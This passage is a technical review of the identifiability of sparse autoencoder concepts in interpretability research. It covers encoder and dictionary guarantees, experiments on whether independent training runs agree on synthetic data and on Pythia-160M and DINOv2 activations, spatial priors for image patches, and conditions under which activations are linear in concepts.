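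The guarantee can also be built into the dictionary before training. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), most entries of the dictionary are zero, and the nonzero ones lie where any small group of atoms will reach many different coordinates. For a suitable pattern, every vector u with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies

‖Du‖₁ ≥ C‖u‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and C is a positive constant. No such combination of atoms can add up to zero, so the spark exceeds 2k without any check. The constant also covers imperfect reconstruction. If two k-sparse codes decode to points that differ by r in this measure, the codes themselves differ by at most r/C.

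The guarantee applies to the sparsest code for the given dictionary, which a fast encoder may not find. It also requires a new assumption, that the concepts line up with the network's coordinates so as to produce the pattern of zeros. Rotating the activation space would destroy this pattern, as it would for Moran and colleagues' sparse decoder. If the assumption fails, the dictionary will be wrong even though it is well behaved.

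### What a guarantee for the encoder would need

For a trained encoder to return the right concepts, up to harmless changes, theory currently requires three things.

1. The true prior and decoder belong to the stated class, and only harmless changes pass both tests of the intersection theorem.
2. The trained model reproduces the data distribution exactly.
3. The encoder returns that model's posterior.

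A perfect fit does not establish the first condition. Suppose that every observation contains "red" and "round" at equal strength, so that all the points lie on the line through the origin and (1, 1). A model whose only concept is "cherry" fits these data perfectly. It is unique up to scale among one-concept linear models, and its encoder can be exact. It is still wrong, because two concepts produced the data. The true mechanism lies outside the model class, although the true data distribution lies inside it. Squires and Ravikumar define misspecification as the case in which no model in the class matches the data, and they leave identifiability in that case as an open problem. Unlike the mismatch in this example, that kind can show up as a poor fit.

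The second condition is a problem because the theorem covers only models that fit exactly and does not limit how far the concepts of two nearly equivalent models can differ. For example, linear component analysis can in theory identify two independent concepts with an excess kurtosis of 0.1, which makes them only slightly heavier-tailed than Gaussians. Rotating them by 45 degrees mixes them completely, but the squares of the two mixtures have a covariance of just 0.05. Detecting a covariance that small at two standard errors takes about 6,400 observations, even with no noise and only two concepts.

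The third condition fails for the encoders in common use. Hindupur and colleagues showed that these apply a linear map and then project the result onto a set of allowed codes. Squires and Ravikumar point out that allowing only models for which such an encoder is exact would not give a guarantee through their intersection theorem. The theorem needs separate restrictions on the prior and the decoder, and this restriction involves both.

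When only one concept in the three-atom dictionary is active at a time, a ReLU encoder can recover "cherry" exactly if all strengths are fixed, but not if they vary. Whether this dictionary belongs to the class therefore depends on the prior.

For sparse codes, the restriction would even leave the class empty. The dictionary-learning theorem establishes that the dictionary is unique by assuming that any set of up to k concepts can occur at any strengths. O'Neill and colleagues use a rank argument to show that, under this assumption, no ReLU or TopK encoder is exact when k is at least 2 and there are more atoms than dimensions. Squires and Ravikumar recommend treating such encoders as approximations to the true inverse, and leave open what restrictions on the extractor imply for identifiability.

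## Tests of better encoders and better dictionaries, 2025–2026

No ReLU or TopK encoder can compute overcomplete sparse codes exactly, but an encoder that works in several steps can come closer, and a training penalty can favour a dictionary whose codes are unique. Researchers built both remedies into sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026, so we can check whether the extracted concepts become more reproducible.

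### Matching pursuit as an encoder

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues replaced the one-pass encoder with matching pursuit. Their encoder uses the decoder's atoms and selects them one at a time, as in orthogonal matching pursuit. At each step, it adds the selected atom's inner product with the residual to that atom's coefficient, without refitting the other coefficients. With unit-length atoms, no step can increase the error, so a user can choose the number of steps after training.

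Costa and colleagues designed their matching pursuit encoder for hierarchical concepts. Suppose the atoms are "animal" = (1, 0, 0), "dog" = (0, 1, 0) and "wolf" = (0, 0.9, 0.44), which overlaps heavily with "dog". An activation with "animal" at 0.8 and "dog" at 1 is the point (0.8, 1, 0), and its inner products with the three atoms are 0.8, 1 and 0.9. A TopK encoder with k = 2 and W = Dᵀ therefore selects "dog" and "wolf" and misses "animal". Matching pursuit selects "dog" first, which leaves the residual (0.8, 0, 0). The residual's inner product with "wolf" is zero, so matching pursuit selects "animal" next.

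Costa and colleagues found that existing autoencoders did not faithfully capture the concepts in synthetic hierarchies. Their own autoencoder, applied to a model of images and text, revealed structure common to both. The greedy choice can still be wrong, as it was in the three-atom example. Recovering a hierarchy is a different goal from agreement between training runs, which Nelson and colleagues studied directly.

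### A stable dictionary with undetermined codes

Nelson and colleagues call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the atoms. They prove that runs can give nearly the same dictionary but different codes.

A two-dimensional example has four atoms: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. If coefficients can be negative, each pair can reproduce every point in the plane. Two runs could therefore learn this same dictionary and reconstruct everything perfectly with two active atoms, without ever using an atom in common.

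For larger k, the proof adds more axes and places all remaining atoms in the k-dimensional space that the axes span. Any continuous k-sparse encoder that uses the ambiguous plane then has an alternative that produces the same reconstructions but activates different atoms for some inputs. This is a worst case, since the alternative encoder can use the same k atoms for every input. The theorem gives no estimate of how often training produces such dictionaries.

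### What makes two runs agree

Their positive result relies on the relaxed restricted isometry property, with a relative error δ below one. The theorem also needs these assumptions about both models:

- For every atom, some pair of observed codes has only that atom in common.
- The codes that use a given set of k atoms vary in all k dimensions.
- The data are bounded, and the reconstruction error stays below a fixed limit for every observation.

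The remaining disagreement between the two models is then at most proportional to the reconstruction error. In the proof, each set of active atoms spans a flat patch of the activation space. If both models reconstruct the same data well, each patch in one must lie close to a patch in the other. Two patches that share one atom meet along that atom's direction, so matching the intersections matches the atoms.

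After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra, and found a gap. Their original assumption guaranteed varied observations with the same active atoms in the first model, but those observations could have different active atoms in the second. A stronger assumption about variation repairs the proof. They verified the main argument in Lean but proved the step that starts from the new assumption only on paper.

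### Three changes to the TopK autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues then changed the TopK autoencoder in three ways, adding one change at a time.

The first tests used signed codes. TopK codes are usually restricted to positive values, so a dictionary often needs two nearly opposite atoms to represent both directions of one line. The signed version, which Zhu and colleagues had proposed in 2025, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative.

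Next they added a penalty on overlapping atoms. For a set S of unit-length atoms, it equals

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)², with the sum running over all ordered pairs of different atoms in S.

This is zero only if the atoms are orthogonal. Computing it for every pair of observations would take too much compute, so training uses the 2k atoms with the largest absolute values before the encoder sets any of the values to zero. These atoms are the most likely to represent the same part of the activation.

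The last change was an encoder with five steps,

c(t + 1) = AbsTopK(S c(t) + W(z − b)),

where AbsTopK is the signed selection rule and S is now a learned matrix. The encoder starts from c(0) = 0. This is LISTA with a different nonlinearity, but it learns from the reconstruction error instead of copying codes that a solver has already found.

As written, the matrix S has an entry for every pair of atoms. With 4,096 atoms, S has 16.8 million entries, compared with 6.3 million in W and the dictionary combined. Training on Pythia-160M took about five hours instead of four, and Nelson and colleagues say that their changes scale extremely well. But with 65,536 atoms, a full S would have 4.3 billion entries.

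### Near-perfect agreement on synthetic data

The synthetic observations had 768 dimensions and contained no noise. Each combined 40 of the 4,096 true atoms, and the autoencoders had the right number of atoms and the right k. In one dataset the true atoms pointed in random directions, and in the other they formed clusters.

To compare two runs, Nelson and colleagues paired atoms from one run with similar atoms from the other. They then measured the overlap of the active sets, which is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. They also ran orthogonal matching pursuit on each learned dictionary. If this solver's codes agree between runs when the encoder's do not, the encoder is the source of the disagreement.

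| True atoms | Autoencoder | Squared error | Overlap, encoder | Overlap, solver | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| Random | Signed | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| Random | Signed, penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| Random | Signed, penalty, five steps | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.633 |
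| Clustered | Signed | 0.303 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.804 |
| Clustered | Signed, penalty | 0.319 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| Clustered | Signed, penalty, five steps | 0.040 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.932 |

An overlap of 0.113 means that two runs share about eight of their 40 active atoms. Much of this failure comes from assuming the wrong generative model, because the true concept values were Gaussian and half were negative. A dictionary with only positive coefficients would need 8,192 atoms to represent 4,096 such concepts.

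Signed codes correct this mismatch, leaving mostly the encoder's error. With random atoms, the signed dictionaries were similar enough for the solver to reach an overlap of 0.914, but the one-pass encoder reached only 0.487. Using five steps instead of one pass closed the gap and removed nearly all the reconstruction error. This is the clearest evidence so far that a weak encoder can make concepts irreproducible even when the generative model is right.

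The penalty made no difference with random atoms, which already overlap about as little as the penalty could make them. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected R is 79/768, or 0.10, and the signed dictionary's R was 0.106 without the penalty. With clustered atoms, the penalty lowered R from 0.229 to 0.095 and raised the encoder's overlap from 0.393 to 0.497. But R was back at 0.230 in the five-step model, which agreed best between runs. The true atoms in this dataset overlap, so a penalty that forces learned atoms apart may also force them away from the true ones.

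### The contrast on real activations

The pattern changed on real activations. Nelson and colleagues trained the same four designs, again with 4,096 atoms and k = 40, on 512 million activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and on activations from the image model DINOv2. The difference in values below is the distance between the two runs' codes, divided by the codes' average length.

| Activations | Autoencoder | Squared error | Overlap, encoder | Difference in values | Overlap, solver | Dictionary similarity |
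|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed, penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed, penalty, five steps | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| DINOv2 | Signed | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
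| DINOv2 | Signed, penalty | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2 | Signed, penalty, five steps | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.451 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both models, but also the lowest overlap between runs. On Pythia, two of its runs shared about 22 of 40 active atoms, compared with 23 for TopK and 31 for signed codes alone. However, its code values on Pythia differed less between runs (0.297, compared with 0.492 for TopK), so the differences were mainly in weakly active concepts. On DINOv2, its code values had no such advantage.

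On Pythia, the penalty made the solver's codes more reproducible, as the theory requires, raising their overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, but the overlap of the encoder's codes fell from 0.631 to 0.526. On DINOv2, the penalty raised both overlaps.

For all eight autoencoders, the solver's codes agreed less than the encoder's. A tiny change in the dictionary can make a greedy solver choose a different atom, which then changes every later choice. A nearly linear encoder responds more gradually. High agreement between one-pass encoders may therefore come partly from their simplicity, since two encoders with the same limitations can make the same mistakes.

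Reproducibility did not predict usefulness either. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, signed codes alone had the worst result on three of four measures for Pythia, despite being the most reproducible. The five-step encoder preserved the language model's predictions best, with a loss of 3.906 against 3.974 for TopK. Classifiers built on the concepts scored between 0.906 and 0.909 for all designs. TopK was best at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier by setting concepts to zero, scoring 0.381 against 0.293 for the five-step encoder. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test may favour TopK because zero clearly means "absent" when values can't be negative.

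### Training failure or the wrong model

Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to optimisation. The five-step encoder's low error shows that it can represent better codes, but different runs may converge to different solutions. They add that the dictionaries may be too small for the data.

Their theorem can't settle the question, because real activations are far outside its conditions. Even 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions give a δ of about 0.75. With that δ and k = 40, the theorem requires a reconstruction error of at most about 0.002 for an activation of length one, under the most favourable assumption about how varied the codes are. The five-step model on Pythia has an average squared error of 0.148, or a distance of about 0.38. Its error on the random synthetic atoms, a distance of about 0.03, is also too large. The theorem identifies properties that help two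 runs agree, but it doesn't guarantee agreement for any of these models.

Training failure certainly plays some part. The five-step model stopped at an error of 0.040 and an overlap of 0.873 on the clustered synthetic data, even though a perfect solution existed.

However, a wrong generative model would produce the same contrast even with perfect training. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle, and an autoencoder has three signed atoms but can use only one per input. The best dictionary has its atoms 60 degrees apart and leaves about 9% of the squared length unexplained. Rotating all three atoms together doesn't change this error. If two runs end up 30 degrees apart, their matched atoms have a similarity of 0.87, but the runs choose matching atoms for only half of the inputs. A better encoder wouldn't make the runs agree more often, because both encoders already choose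 the best atom for every input.

The real activations show a similar combination of substantial error, dictionary similarities between 0.80 and 0.87, and much lower overlaps. This does not prove that the activations lie on curves, because the synthetic tests used exactly 40 active concepts, the right number of atoms and a linear decoder, and nobody knows whether any of these conditions holds for Pythia. Song and colleagues also found that synthetic runs disagree when the dictionary has too few atoms.

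Training new five-step autoencoders on the reconstructions of a trained autoencoder could separate the explanations, because a dictionary of the same size can fit those reconstructions perfectly. If the new autoencoders agreed almost completely, the original disagreement would come mostly from the mismatch between model and data. If they still disagreed, training would be the more likely cause.

### A prior that links neighbouring patches

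One likely mismatch is the assumption that each activation's concepts are independent of those nearby. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues examine this assumption for image models, which divide a picture into small squares called patches and compute an activation for each. The usual loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each patch, so shuffling the patches along with their codes doesn't change the loss. The corresponding prior treats the patches as independent.

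Patches in a real image are dependent, since an object usually covers several of them. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. An autoencoder that doesn't model this dependence isn't trained to describe a lawn consistently. If its dictionary contains two near-copies of "grass", it can use one on some patches and the other on the rest, which leaves gaps in each one's activation map.

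Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the code of patch i into a smooth part sᵢ, which should resemble the neighbours' smooth parts, and a local part rᵢ, which should differ from the neighbours' local parts. For two neighbouring patches and a link of weight one, the prior adds this to the usual loss:

(μ/2) (‖s₁ − s₂‖² + ‖r₁ + r₂‖²),

where μ sets the strength of the spatial prior. If both patches show grass at strength 1, using the same smooth atom for both costs nothing extra, while using a different copy for each costs μ. In the local part, a concept active on one patch costs μ/2, but the same concept active on both costs 2μ. The prior therefore assigns widespread content to the smooth part and small details to the local part.

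Finding the most probable codes would again require a separate search for every image, so Mencattini and colleagues amortise the search with an encoder. The encoder predicts a patch's smooth code from the neighbouring patches alone, subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the patch, and encodes the remainder as the local code.

The first test used synthetic grids with known concepts and compared each autoencoder design with its spatial version in 300 matched runs. In every run, the spatial versions of TopK and BatchTopK recovered the concepts better but reconstructed the data less well. With ReLU, the spatial version recovered the concepts better in about 85% of runs. With JumpReLU, it almost always recovered the concepts better and always reconstructed the data better. The data did not follow the assumed prior exactly, but they contained smooth and local components, which suits the method.

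One test used photographs with labelled regions. It compared the F1 score of the best single concept for each object class with that of a trained linear classifier. The spatial version of TopK raised this relative score from 57.5% to 65.4%, but lost more of the fine detail in the activations. Part of the gain may come from letting the encoder see neighbouring patches. The synthetic tests controlled for this by training the same two-part model without the spatial prior, and adding the prior improved F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points.

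These results concern recovery and interpretability, and the main experiments don't measure whether repeated runs find the same atoms. The derivation shows which codes are most probable for a given dictionary, but not that the data allow only one dictionary. In the models of Yi and colleagues, a known attribute that changes the prior can rule out alternative concepts. Neighbouring patches also provide context, but their concepts are unknown too.

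Mencattini and colleagues also point out that when only a limited number of atoms can be active, atoms that mix several concepts can reconstruct the data better than atoms that each represent one, so low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the concepts have been separated. If such mixing happens in Pythia, a stronger encoder may lower the error by finding more efficient mixtures, which may differ between runs.

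### When activations are linear in the concepts

All these autoencoders assume a linear decoder. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training gives a network activations that fit this assumption. They study a network trained to predict labels whose log-probabilities are linear in the hidden concepts, apart from a normalising term. The answer depends on what they call the effective dimension, the number of independent combinations of concepts that affect the labels.

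If the activation has at least as many dimensions as the effective dimension, the part of it that affects the prediction is a linear function of the concepts in every optimal network. If it has fewer, the optimal activation is generally a nonlinear function of the concepts. In simulations with an effective dimension of 8, nonlinear encoders predicted better than linear ones when the activation had 2, 4 or 6 dimensions, and the advantage disappeared at 8.

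This suggests another possible mismatch for language models. A model with 768-dimensional activations must predict tens of thousands of tokens. If the true probabilities depend on more than 768 combinations of concepts, the best activations would not be linear in the concepts, and no linear dictionary would recover the concepts exactly. The theorem assumes perfect training and concerns the layer that feeds the output, so it doesn't establish that this mismatch occurs in practice.

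Even with linearity, each neuron can mix several concepts. Zhou and Klindt prove that neurons align with single concepts if there are exactly as many neurons as concepts, activations can't be negative, and training reaches the solution with the least total activity for a fixed amount of variation. They also assume that the concepts are nonnegative and that, for each label, they are independent and exponentially distributed, with the same entropy for every label.

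For example, suppose two such concepts each have mean 1 and variance 1, and the labels are ignored. If each neuron copies one concept, the average sum of squared activations is 4. If the neurons instead compute 0.8c₁ + 0.6c₂ and 0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂, their total variance is still 2, but the average sum of squares rises to 5.92 because both means are higher. Mixing therefore raises the energy when all weights are positive. If negative weights are allowed, the neurons can compute (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2, and the average is again 4.

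Even in this favourable case, training was unreliable. In simulations with five concepts, all ten networks recovered the concepts up to linear mixing, but after a million updates only three had neurons closely aligned with single concepts. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, all ten did. The theory guaranteed a unique answer in this case, and the difficulty lay in training. Nelson and colleagues suspect the same difficulty in sparse autoencoders.

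The theorem closest to superposition covers the case where there are more concepts than neurons. It requires that the labels depend on the concepts only through a compressed measurement A*c, that the activation have at least as many dimensions as this measurement, and that at most k concepts be active. If the spark of A* exceeds 2k, the activation inherits this property, so every activation has a unique k-sparse code even though each neuron mixes many concepts.

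Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 concepts in eight dimensions. When they gave an L1 solver the dictionary, the matrix that mixes the concepts, it recovered the codes almost perfectly with one, two or three active concepts. When they used dictionary learning to estimate the matrix as well, the average correlation with the true concepts was about 0.86 for one active concept and notably lower for two or three. The dictionary was therefore not easy to learn, even though the codes were unique once it was known and the assumptions held by construction.

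The true concepts in real networks are unknown, so the theory was tested indirectly. If selective neurons each represent a true concept, other systems trained on similar data should contain matching neurons. This prediction held for all twelve ordered pairs of four image models, and more weakly for three language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations between selectivity and matching were 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant. The pattern in the models fits the theory, but selective neurons might also match better because they respond to common, conspicuous things that any network would learn to detect.
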